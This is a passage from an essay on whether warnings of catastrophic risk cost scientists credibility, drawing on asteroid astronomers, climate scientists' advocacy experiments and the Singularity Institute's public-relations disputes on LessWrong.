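Morrison gives one side's account, but the transcript of a speech Teller gave in 1995 supports part of it. By then Teller had adopted the astronomers' estimates of how often impacts occur and their one-kilometre threshold for a worldwide disaster, but he still wanted nuclear tests. He also advised his colleagues to present their case "very truthfully but emphasizing the things that ought to be emphasized".

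### Did the astronomers help to legitimise space weapons?

In *Colliding Worlds*, Mellor (2007) argued that asteroid research had helped to make war in space seem legitimate. The astronomers had kept meeting missile-defence scientists despite their own concerns about weapons in space. Mellor, who studies science communication, thought they did so because they were telling a story in which technology saves Earth from a threat from the sky, and that story required a weapon.

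Some later events fit her argument. The Defense Department planned to send its Clementine spacecraft past an asteroid to test sensors and navigation equipment. In 2007 NASA told Congress that nuclear explosions were the most effective way to deflect an asteroid, and Scientific American presented this as a counterargument to senior American statesmen's call for a world without nuclear weapons. The Center for Public Integrity reported that in 2012 Los Alamos was still promoting its simulations of nuclear explosions on asteroids.

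Morrison had published much of the astronomers' answer four years before Mellor's article. The astronomers had contradicted Wood at Los Alamos and blocked Teller's nuclear tests at Erice. Sagan, whose early publicity for nuclear winter had made him a target, was among the most worried. He pointed out that anyone able to steer an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it. In a 1994 article, Sagan and Ostro wrote that the nuclear option had "unsurprisingly" attracted parts of the defence establishment. They also conceded that impacts were far from humanity's most pressing problem, since smoking was killing about 3 million people a year.

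This record shows that most of the astronomers did not want nuclear weapons in space, but it doesn't fully answer Mellor, because her argument is about the effect of their warnings rather than their intentions. Every credible statement that asteroids were dangerous gave the weapons laboratories a peaceful reason to continue their work. The astronomers could have avoided this only by keeping quiet about a real danger. So far the outcome has been closer to what they wanted. NASA first changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022, by crashing a spacecraft into it without explosives.

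### A collision that everyone could watch

In 1993 Shoemaker, his wife Carolyn and David Levy discovered a comet that had broken into pieces near Jupiter. Astronomers soon calculated that the pieces would hit the planet in July 1994. They did, and the largest left dark marks as big as the Earth. The science-fiction writer and physicist Benford wrote in *The Big Wham* that the spectacle had struck a "clear, vibrant chord" with the public.

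That same week, the House science committee voted to require NASA to produce a plan for cataloguing, within ten years, the comets and asteroids over a kilometre wide that cross the Earth's orbit. Shoemaker led the group that wrote the plan, NASA's *NEO Survey Workgroup Report*, which included a five-year budget. By 1998 NASA had adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects of this size within a decade.

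Careful communication had some effect before the comet hit. In early 1993 Time reported that Congress had stopped giggling, and George Brown, who chaired the House committee, was arguing that the danger was real and that the government could address it at a reasonable price. But Congress had not paid for the six telescopes. The comet therefore probably did more than the reports to bring about a decision, though the Spaceguard Survey had given Congress a costed proposal to return to. Their influence is hard to judge more exactly because four years passed between the committee's vote and NASA's goal, and the discovery of the dinosaur-era crater in Mexico and the Swift–Tuttle scare had also drawn attention to the subject.

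The comet also tested the astronomers' forecasting in public. They correctly predicted the month of the collision more than a year ahead, whereas Sagan's Kuwait forecast had been wrong.

NASA never built the six telescopes. It paid for searches with existing ones instead. One of the most productive searches, run by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, used telescopes designed for the Air Force to track satellites. In 2011 NASA announced that astronomers had reached the 90 per cent goal, about three years late. These large asteroids numbered roughly 1,000, half as many as Morrison's group had estimated. The correction did little harm to the astronomers' reputation, perhaps because they had asked for money to replace an estimate with a count. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, considers no other existential risk "as well-handled".

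### The asteroid that was never going to hit

On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, director of the Minor Planet Center, which collects the world's asteroid observations, announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 was "virtually certain" to pass closer to the Earth than the Moon in October 2028, and that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". Sawyer reported in *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System* that Marsden had not meant to spread the news so widely. A spokesman for the American Astronomical Society persuaded him to release it over the internet, and it made headlines around the world.

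Overnight, two astronomers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) found the asteroid in photographs from 1990. Using positions that spanned eight years instead of three months, their colleagues Paul Chodas and Donald Yeomans calculated that it would miss Earth by nearly a million kilometres. Marsden was giving television interviews all day and heard about the result from reporters.

There had never been any realistic danger of a collision in 2028, although many people concluded that the new photographs had removed one. Chodas and Yeomans (1998), in *Could Asteroid 1997 XF11 Collide with Earth?*, explained why. Three months of observations had left a large uncertainty about how far along its orbit the asteroid would be, but very little about the path itself. The region through which it might pass was a strip more than 1,000 times longer than it was wide, and the nearest part of the strip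 was about 28,000 kilometres from the Earth. In the same way, someone who knows where a railway line runs, but not when the next train is due, can be sure that the train won't hit a house a mile from the track. Marsden had not calculated the probability of a collision or asked anyone else to check his conclusion.

Marsden (1999), in *1997 XF11*, defended the announcement. He admitted that "virtually certain" was a little strong, since a later analysis put the chance of a pass inside the Moon's orbit at 72 per cent. But he said other astronomers had neglected the asteroid until he spoke up, and that they found the old photographs so quickly because of his appeal. He had also found that, on the original data, the 2028 encounter could have shifted the asteroid onto a path that hit the Earth in a later year, such as 2040, with a chance of up to 1 in 100,000.

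Marsden was right that the asteroid deserved more observations. But by Chapman's figures, the chance of an undiscovered asteroid of that size hitting before 2028 was about ten times higher than 1 in 100,000, so the result hardly justified an alarm. Marsden could also have asked astronomers for old photographs without telling the press that a collision was possible.

Chapman blamed the way Marsden handled data as well as his wording. Marsden's policy was to keep observations for a month before releasing them, so nobody else could analyse the full set. Once he released them, other specialists ruled out a collision within hours. Two of them asked him that evening to correct his statement, and he refused.

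### Checking first, and a scale for the public

NASA and the International Astronomical Union (IAU) began drawing up new procedures within weeks. Under the IAU's *Position Statement* (2001), anyone who predicts a possible impact can send the data and calculations to a small team of specialists, who review them confidentially and normally reply within 72 hours. The IAU encourages this review when the predicted impact is at least as likely as one by an unknown asteroid of similar size over the same period. The review is voluntary and cannot block publication, so it relies on astronomers not wanting to repeat Marsden's experience.

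The IAU also adopted the Torino scale in 1999. Richard Binzel of MIT had devised it to give the public a single number from 0 to 10 that combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do. Level 0 means effectively no risk, level 3 means at least a 1 per cent chance of local destruction, and level 10 means a certain global catastrophe. The number doesn't depend on how soon the impact would happen.

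At first the scale alarmed some of the people it was meant to reassure. MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* describes how Binzel and his colleagues kept the calculations but changed the wording for levels 2 to 4 from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". They also stressed that further observations would almost always bring the level down to 0. The asteroid Apophis had reached level 4 in December 2004, and more tracking soon ruled out a collision in 2029. A 2014 workshop of the International Asteroid Warning Network, summarised in slides by IAWN (2016), still found probability scales "of limited value" for lay audiences.

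### 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile first spotted the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was about 60 metres wide, big enough to devastate a city but no threat to civilisation. Several centres calculated its orbit independently. Slides by IAWN (2025) show that they made the result official on 27 January, when all of them had put the chance of an impact in December 2032 above 1 per cent. IAWN issued its formal notice two days later, and the asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale.

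The probability kept rising, to 2.3 per cent and then, on 18 February, to 3.1 per cent, the highest that NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) calculated 2.8 per cent on the same day. New observations cut NASA's figure to 1.5 per cent on 19 February and 0.28 per cent a day later. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives the eventual figure as 0.004 per cent.

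When an asteroid is going to miss narrowly, the estimated chance of a collision usually rises and then suddenly falls, which can look like a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the asteroid could be anywhere along a line 100 Earth-widths long, and that the Earth occupies one of those widths. The chance of a collision is 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 33 widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls to zero. In slides from early February, the warning network predicted that the probability would most likely end up below 0.1 per cent, but might go above 20 per cent first.

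The press was less restrained, and by February it was regularly describing the asteroid as a "city killer" or a potential apocalypse, according to *Why we should get used to being worried about asteroids* (Griffin, 2025). In *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*, Stahl (2025) worried that after enough of these stories people would ignore a warning about an asteroid that really was going to hit. The fear is reasonable, but Stahl did not report a measured loss of trust.

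The astronomers had not raised a false alarm in the way Marsden had. If their probabilities are accurate, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 3 per cent chance of impact will miss, so one miss is no evidence against those probabilities. Only two sizeable asteroids have passed 2 per cent, too few to test the probabilities at that level, but outsiders could follow every step of the calculation. NASA and ESA published their changing estimates as they made them, and Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* reports that the two agencies used independent software to check each other's orbit calculations. They kept tracking the asteroid because it still had a small chance of hitting the Moon, and ruled that out too in March 2026.

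## Climate scientists: does advocacy cost them credibility?

More people have a reason to question the motives of climate scientists than those of astronomers who catalogue asteroids. Few people lose money because of an asteroid catalogue, but if governments acted on climate scientists' warnings, people would have to change how they travel, heat their homes and generate electricity. Most climate scientists are not predicting human extinction, but their experience is relevant to warnings of existential risk because researchers have repeatedly tested whether a climate scientist who calls for action becomes less believable.

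### Hansen's 99 per cent

On 23 June 1988, during a drought and a heatwave, James Hansen told the US Senate's energy committee that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began. He said he had a high degree of confidence that the greenhouse effect, in which carbon dioxide and other gases trap heat, was causing the warming. Hansen directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and had led work on one of the main computer models of the climate, so he had both status and technical credibility.

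Hansen's most quoted number was 99 per cent, his confidence that the warming was a real trend. The world was about 0.4 °C warmer than its average for 1950 to 1980, and he put the probability of a chance warming of that size at about 1 per cent. Newspapers also reported the 99 per cent as his confidence about the cause, which is a stronger claim, because a real trend could have natural causes. Thirty years of records also give little evidence of how far the climate drifts by itself over a century.

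Many of Hansen's colleagues accepted that greenhouse gases would warm the planet but thought it too early to say that they already had. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments, judged that scientists were unlikely to detect the effect unequivocally for a decade or more. Five years later it concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. Hansen had been right about the cause, but that doesn't show that the evidence available in 1988 justified his confidence.

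Hansen's testimony did him little lasting harm among specialists. The National Academy of Sciences, which had turned Sagan down, elected him in 1996, and Hansen ran the institute until 2013. One likely reason is that later research strengthened Hansen's main claim but weakened Sagan's.

Policymakers listened to Hansen and then resisted him. In 1989 the White House budget office altered the text of his next Senate testimony to make his conclusions sound less certain, and he told the senators so. In 1992 governments signed a climate convention that set no binding limits on emissions. Many others had also pressed for it, so nobody can say how much his testimony contributed.

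### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

Stephen Schneider, who had helped revise nuclear winter down to "nuclear autumn", described the problem in a 1989 interview with Discover magazine. Opponents have quoted part of his answer ever since. He reprinted the whole passage in the American Physical Society's newsletter in 1996.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that scientists have a duty to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But they are also human beings who would like to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, he said, and for that they need public support, and therefore a lot of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements," he said, and make little mention of doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to decide "what the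 right balance is between being effective and being honest", he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

Schneider was replying to the economist Julian Simon, who had quoted him as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and Simon himself told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to print. Schneider complained that people who quoted the real passage almost always left out the last sentence and the phrase "double ethical bind". One exception is the climatologist Judith Curry, a frequent critic of how her colleagues handle uncertainty, who included both when she quoted the passage on her blog (Curry, 2011).

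The last sentence makes it hard to claim that Schneider was recommending dishonesty, though a sceptic can still ask which of the two a scientist should give up when it is impossible to be both. Schneider answered that by "being honest" he had meant covering every caveat in depth, which nobody has time to do on television. A short statement can be incomplete without being false, but omissions can also mislead, as when Sagan gave *Parade*'s readers temperatures for a planet without oceans.

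To resolve this dilemma, Schneider proposed that scientists use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and that they write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. Writing at several lengths works only if the detailed version is already available, which it wasn't when Sagan wrote for *Parade*. Schneider also urged scientists to tell audiences that science can address what could happen and how likely it is, but that deciding what to do about it is a value judgment.

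### Calling for a policy

Nobody knows how the public would have judged either man if he had kept quiet, so their careers can't show how advocacy affects a typical listener. Researchers can test that effect in an experiment by showing randomly chosen groups the same scientist saying different things.

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether advocacy reduces a climate scientist's credibility. More than 1,200 American adults read a short biography and one Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. The post promoted an interview with Wilson, and what he said in it varied across six versions. In the mildest, he reported a recent finding, for example that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, urged action without naming a policy, or backed a specific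 measure. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, an article in The Conversation by a member of the team, describes the results.

Wilson's credibility held up in five of the six versions, including one in which he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly, according to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not noticeably change.

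Kotcher's team thought that readers had reacted to nuclear power rather than to advocacy in general. That is plausible, but the team tested only one statement about nuclear power, so it couldn't tell whether readers disliked the policy, were surprised to hear it from a climate scientist, or thought that a weather expert shouldn't be recommending reactors.

The treatment was also very mild, since participants saw only a post about an interview, not the interview itself. Wilson, an older white man, fit the stereotype of a scientist and said nothing about a political party. Conservatives found him less credible than other readers did, whether or not he advocated anything. The climate scientist Simon Donner, quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

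*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) used Dr Wilson again. In late 2015 the researchers showed 2,453 Americans part of an opinion article he had supposedly written for *USA Today* about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the dangers. A second added a policy that few people would object to, and a third added a controversial one. Readers then rated Wilson on nine qualities, such as competence, honesty and concern for society, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score from 1 to 8.

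Recommending tax rebates for solar panels raised the scientist's credibility score on climate change by 0.29 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Recommending a more controversial climate policy did not change it. On flu, calling for compulsory vaccination of all Americans lowered his score by 0.38 points. But on severe weather, proposing restrictions on coastal development raised it by 0.26 points, even though readers also considered that policy controversial. Controversy alone can't explain the loss over flu. Beall and colleagues suggest the difference may be that compulsory vaccination affects everybody, while few people own land by the sea.

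The statistical evidence is much stronger for the loss over flu than for the gain over climate, which passed only the usual 5 per cent threshold in a study that made eight such comparisons. The rating scale was also faulty, with eight buttons but labels from 1 to 7, though this probably affected every group alike.

The same participants judged Wilson's motives. On all four subjects, they rated him as more credible if they thought he wanted to serve the public and less credible if they thought he was promoting himself. Whether they thought his political views motivated him made no difference. These are only correlations, since the researchers could not assign motives at random, and participants who already liked Wilson may have assumed his motives were good.

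*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) tested advocacy under close to ideal conditions. In January 2025, the researchers showed about 1,000 Dutch adults an article on the benefits of replacing garden tiles with plants, and analysed responses from 996 of them. The article came from a question-and-answer website and was presented under the name of an invented professor. The neutral version gave only the facts. In the advocating version, the professor also said what he believed as a scientist, told everyone to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own.

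Average credibility was between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 in every group. The advocating professor scored slightly higher, mostly because readers found him more sensitive. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined readers who saw a photograph with those who saw a chart and compared the two texts. Readers who worried less about climate change tended to rate the advocate lower, and those who worried more tended to rate him higher, but this effect was also small.

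The advocating text was also more personal and showed the professor following his own advice. Either feature, rather than the advocacy, could explain the gain. Hardly anyone objects to plants in gardens, so the result is weak evidence of how readers would react to a scientist advocating a carbon tax. The advocating text made the professor slightly more likeable, but it did not make readers with gardens feel any more called to act.

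### Taking sides in an election

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president over Donald Trump. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how the endorsement affected the journal's reputation with 4,260 Americans in summer 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement with a screenshot, and the other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design. The main analysis covered the 3,885 who preferred Biden or Trump.

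Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. If trust follows a bell curve, roughly 80 per cent of the Trump supporters who hadn't read about the endorsement trusted *Nature*'s knowledge more than the average Trump supporter who had. Biden supporters' trust in its knowledge rose by only 0.11, and their trust in its impartiality did not clearly change.

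The endorsement also affected behaviour. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants. In the comparison group, 37 per cent of Trump supporters asked for *Nature*'s article, but about 23 per cent did among those who had read about the endorsement. Trust in American scientists in general also fell among these readers, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. There was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

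The damage had limits. Trump supporters who had just learned of the endorsement were about as likely as those who hadn't to believe a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Zhang measured reactions only once, so the distrust may have faded. The experiment also showed the endorsement to people who might never have heard of it otherwise.

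Individual academics take sides much more often than journals do. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) examined the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022 and found that 44 per cent had taken a position on at least one of five contested subjects, including abortion, immigration and climate action, compared with 7 per cent of other American users. The researchers then showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics whose posts were politically neutral or leaned towards one party. The table gives the average change compared with a neutral academic.

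| Academic's posts | Credibility | Readers' willingness to read the academic's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −10.7% |

The penalty grew with the strength of the posts on both sides, and a second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results. The response differed by party. Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic academics about equally and distrusted Republican ones, while Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican academics. A neutral academic does best on average partly because neither side has a reason to object. An academic who speaks only to people of one party may lose no credibility by agreeing with them, but a warning that needs votes from both parties must also convince the less receptive one.

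Alabrese and colleagues also tested 135 journalists, who help decide which scientists the public hears from. The journalists rated Republican academics 33 per cent less credible than neutral ones and were 40 per cent less likely to include their articles in a newsletter. The penalties for Democratic academics were 5 and 2 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the journalists were liberals, and the few conservatives showed a comparable bias in the other direction.

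### Protest and personal conduct

Climate scientists can also lose credibility because of how they live. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari and colleagues tested how people respond to a climate researcher's carbon footprint. According to van Sebille and colleagues' summary of the work, a large footprint greatly reduced the researcher's credibility and weakened readers' intentions to save energy. Attari's team found in a 2019 follow-up that a large footprint also reduced support for the policies the researcher recommended.

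A scientist's flights have no bearing on how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, but a small carbon footprint is modest evidence of sincere concern because it requires some sacrifice. Conduct is weaker evidence of whether a scientist sincerely supports a policy. A scientist can consistently favour a tax on flying and continue to fly, because one person's restraint makes almost no difference to the climate, whereas a tax would change the behaviour of millions.

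Scientists who protest also make sacrifices, especially if they are arrested, but they do not seem to earn the same respect. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, showed Americans two profiles of environmental scientists, one an activist and one not. In the first experiment, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave public lectures and interviews. The 491 participants considered the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, by about 0.15 standard deviations, but were equally persuaded by both.

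In the second experiment, with 636 participants, police had arrested the activist for trying to block a train carrying methane or plastic goods. The other scientist taught and organised lectures. Participants again rated the activist lower, and this time they also trusted the activist's whole field less.

The profiles in the first experiment differed in more than activism. The activist said there was no strong divide between research and activism, while the other scientist promised to convey findings "as a neutral expert". Some participants may have objected to the activist's remark rather than to the rallies. Every participant also read both profiles, which made the contrast more obvious than it would be in a newspaper.

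Other work on protest has found mixed results. Thürmer and colleagues cite a large experiment in which joining a protest against oil and gas drilling did no more harm to a scientist's credibility than endorsing it. The experiment didn't include a scientist who stayed out of the dispute, so it can't show whether joining and endorsing both reduced credibility. Thürmer and colleagues also describe a survey taken just before and after the 2017 March for Science, a series of rallies across the United States. Afterward, liberals thought better of scientists and conservatives thought worse of them.

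*Values in environmental research* reports two experiments which suggest that scientists may also seem less credible when they state their values. The effect depended partly on whether the audience shared those values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against them. The case of a conclusion that goes against the scientist's values resembles the 1966 experiment in which a criminal persuaded people by arguing for tougher law enforcement. Accusations about motive can also do more damage than accusations about skill. In the experiments reported in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, alleging a conflict of interest changed people's attitudes to a scientist's claim, while alleging sloppy work or a poor education did not.

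### Why the results differ

Donner's theory of advocacy offers one explanation for why Dr Wilson lost almost no credibility by advocating action, while *Nature* lost a great deal by endorsing Biden. Donner ranks scientists' public statements by how much they depend on the speaker's values as well as on evidence, and expects the risk to credibility to rise with that dependence. A call for action on climate change ranks low, a call for a specific policy ranks higher, and advice on how to vote ranks near the top. Zhang argues that the harm from the endorsement fits this pattern.

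The scale doesn't explain every result. Restrictions on coastal development and compulsory flu vaccination are both specific and controversial, yet one helped Wilson and the other hurt him. Listeners' expectations also seem to matter. Beall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people thought a climate scientist was trying to persuade them even when he only reported findings. If listeners already assume that climate scientists want action, hearing one ask for it tells them nothing new. Similarly, Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure it would. Zhang argues that both groups should have reacted alike if the screenshot had merely put them in a partisan mood.

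When a scientist endorses a political party, listeners also have a reason to expect more false alarms, because the scientist may be making claims to help the party. Advocating a policy need not have this effect, since someone who has honestly concluded that a danger is real would normally want a government to act. Personal conduct instead affects whether listeners think the scientist believes the warning.

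None of these experiments tested the fault that colleagues saw in Hansen or the temptation that Schneider described. They varied what the scientist asked for or how the scientist behaved, but never compared a careful claim with an exaggerated one. In the Dutch experiment, the advocating professor admitted more uncertainty than the neutral one. Campaigners therefore can't cite these results as evidence that scientists can overstate a danger without losing credibility.

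The experiments measured ratings by the public, and in one case by journalists, but not what legislators do. A legislator has staff who can consult other specialists, a party that expects loyalty, and voters who may care more about petrol prices than about a scientist's sincerity. Those voters' distrust of a scientist might influence the legislator, but a fall of 0.3 points on a survey scale could easily have no effect on a vote. An endorsement could also please the party in power even if it offends half the public.

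The researchers also did not test a warning from a little-known group. Dr Wilson was a recognised expert, the Dutch author was a professor, and Zhang reminded participants that *Nature* is among the world's most prestigious journals. Speakers with that much credibility can lose a little without much harm. An unknown group has less to lose, but its policy demands may be the first thing listeners learn about it, and if those demands are unpopular, it has no earlier reputation to offset them.

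### What climate scientists worry about

Many climate scientists fear their colleagues' judgment more than the public's. In *Advocacy*, Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) report interviews with 47 experts, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain. The interviews took place in 2018, before more climate scientists took up civil disobedience, and views may have changed since.

Some interviewees thought that campaigning makes a scientist less objective, or at least makes other people suspect that it does. They worried about scientists who present one side as settled to bring about a policy. Another objection was that scientists abuse their position when they speak with authority on subjects outside their field, because a lay audience can't tell where their expertise ends. Saying "I speak as a citizen" doesn't help much, since journalists invite them as scientists.

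Several also insisted that facts alone can't determine what anyone should do. Messling and colleagues describe a scientist who presents findings to policymakers, sees no change in policy and concludes that they didn't understand. The policymakers may have understood and made a different choice. A scientist who responds by explaining the danger more forcefully has begun to argue for a policy, perhaps without noticing. Anyone who warns a government and gets no response can make the same mistake.

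Other interviewees saw speaking out as part of the job. One compared a silent climate scientist to a doctor who doesn't tell a patient they have cancer. Some said they owed the public an account of work it had paid for. Many felt a duty to correct politicians who misused research in the interviewees' own field, and some of them did not regard this as campaigning. One said, "My job is not to promote climate action, my job is to defend science."

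Keeping quiet did not always protect them either. One interviewee said people had taken his or her silence as support for the other side. But speaking out could cause trouble with colleagues. One scientist said a senior researcher had publicly attacked "me and my mates", without naming them, for seeking exposure and fame. An interviewee who worried about losing colleagues' support said a scientist can't build a career without it.

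The public-opinion experiments did not measure how specialists judge a colleague who campaigns, so they can't show whether this fear is justified. Scientists may well overestimate the risk with the public. The 128 scientists Alabrese and colleagues asked how much political posts would reduce a scientist's credibility expected a larger drop than the experiment had found. Some of Messling's younger interviewees wanted to campaign but planned to wait until they were known for sound research. Hansen was 47 and ran a NASA institute when he testified to the Senate. A junior researcher with the same evidence would probably not have been invited, and would have had more to lose by presenting it so confidently.

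## The Singularity Institute: the dispute over grand claims, 2010 to 2014

Unlike the speakers in the climate experiments, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian charity, had no established reputation. It warned that a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work, could wipe out humanity, and it hoped to work out how to build a "Friendly" one that wouldn't. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had co-founded it in 2000 at the age of 20 and had no university degree.

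In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning well. It was built around several hundred of his essays, known as the Sequences. The institute's staff, donors and critics all wrote there, so they argued about its image in public. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

### How an advocate might harm his own cause

In August 2010 a graduate student in pure mathematics, writing as multifoliaterose, posted *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) on LessWrong. He had met many clever people at university who he wished would take existential risk more seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky didn't believe his claims, and the author thought this had made them less willing to consider the subject at all. His argument has four steps:

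1. A listener who finds one of a speaker's claims unbelievable thinks less of whatever else the speaker supports. If the speaker is an advocate of reducing existential risk, the listener thinks less of that too.
2. The reaction is stronger when the claim looks like a bid for status. Saying that one's own work matters more than almost anybody else's looks like one, and listeners have no way to check it.
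3. People who never heard the claim also keep away from the subject, because they don't want others to associate them with it.
4. A speaker who repels enough of the audience leaves fewer people working on the danger than if he had kept quiet. He has then increased the danger, even if everything he said was true.

His main example was Yudkowsky's answer when a LessWrong reader asked what would happen to the research if a freak meteorite killed him. Yudkowsky said that Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and that a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would have the task of "recognizing another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up". People who saw only the quotation would not have known that a reader had raised the subject.

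The author believed that donating to the institute probably increased existential risk. He advised donors to tell the institute that they would give nothing until it made its staff take great care with claims that people would find incredible. He thought this was the better strategy even if the institute was doing more good than harm.

He made a related point, under the name Jonah S., in the comments on a post by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010). Another commenter, Paul Crowley, had told him that donors don't need to be confident that a gift will reduce the risk, as long as it does so on average. Jonah S. agreed, but said that in practice donors have to be especially careful to make sure that an organisation is making a positive difference.

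### What the argument depends on

Two of the experiments on scientists support the first step. In one, distrust spread from *Nature* to American scientists in general, although *Nature* lost far more trust than the scientists did. In the other, distrust spread from the arrested activist to the activist's whole field. Neither experiment measured whether people became less willing to think about a danger.

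The fourth step also depends on who loses interest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people hear an advocate, and one devotes a career to the problem while 50 lose all interest. If each of the 50 would otherwise have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking up the work, the advocate has gained one career and lost an expected 0.05. If they are talented mathematicians who each had a 1 in 20 chance, he has lost an expected 2.5 careers and done more harm than good.

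The author's evidence came from mathematicians he knew from one setting, and academics dislike boasting more than most people do. In 2012 he acknowledged that the modesty norm is unusually strong in academia and that his criticism had been "off-base" to that extent.

Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the institute, agreed that it had done the cause some harm but thought its net effect was positive. He knew the institute's work much better than the author did, though he also had a reason to think well of it.

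Readers gave evidence for both views in the comments. One had first read Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and found them so clear that he was willing to listen to Yudkowsky's stranger claims. Another said the site had convinced him that technological risks deserve more attention, but that he kept finding things there that set off "red flags". People who had left LessWrong in disgust were unlikely to comment, so the comments probably under-represent those whom the institute repelled. The author's sample of fellow students may over-represent them.

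The worst episode, according to several commenters, had happened a few weeks earlier. A member called Roko had suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible and didn't help create it. Yudkowsky insulted him and deleted the post, and Roko left. One commenter called the episode an extreme public relations disaster. Another doubted that outsiders would ever hear of it or that anyone would publish an account. The online magazine *Slate* published one in July 2014, and Roko's idea, known as "Roko's basilisk", became one of the best-known things about LessWrong.

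But the institute was also attracting some very capable people. It was holding its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, when the August post appeared. Two of the speakers, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, were starting the AI company DeepMind. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, they used the conference to meet the financier Peter Thiel, who supported the institute and then invested in their company. This supports Shulman's view that the institute did more than put people off. It doesn't show that the institute reduced existential risk, because DeepMind set out to build the kind of system the institute feared.

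### Is it dishonest to sound less certain?

Vladimir Nesov, a regular on the forum, objected that a speaker's level of certainty "is not up for grabs". He wrote that people are as confident as they happen to be, and that changing how confident they appear is equivalent to lying.

The author replied in October that a speaker can sound less sure of himself, at least at first, by giving his reasons before his conclusion. This involves no lying, and it makes him easier to follow.

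This is a good answer about order, but the complaint about the meteorite remark was mainly that Yudkowsky had offered such an opinion of himself at all. In the comments, the author said it was standard public relations practice to reveal certain information only if somebody asks. Somebody had asked Yudkowsky, so by that rule he had done nothing wrong. A charity that appeals for money also invites the question. Another commenter pointed out that donors will want to know whether the institute thinks its work is worth more than everyone else's, and that the institute can hardly reply that it lacks the evidence to convince a typical smart person.

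The author also believed that Yudkowsky was too confident, not just too open about his confidence. If so, the remedy is for him to become less confident, and Nesov's objection doesn't apply.

Some listeners gave Yudkowsky credit for bluntness. One reader used to wince when an interviewer asked him something awkward on video, expecting him to dodge, but came to admire his direct answers. The same reader said it would have been sickening to hear him give a more acceptable argument that he didn't believe. Other listeners treat confidence as a sign of character. A programmer wrote that his non-technical colleagues complained that he said "maybe" and "probably" too much, when he was only describing how often software works. To an audience like that, an accurate estimate can sound weak, and a speaker who follows the author's advice may lose some listeners.

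### Are the people who walk away worth having?

According to the author, Vassar thought that anyone who lost interest in existential risk because of remarks like Yudkowsky's was too irrational to be useful. The author said he might have misunderstood and invited Vassar to correct him in public. Other commenters expressed similar views. One preferred a few really good rationalists as allies to a lot of mediocre ones, and expected to have little effect on Congress.

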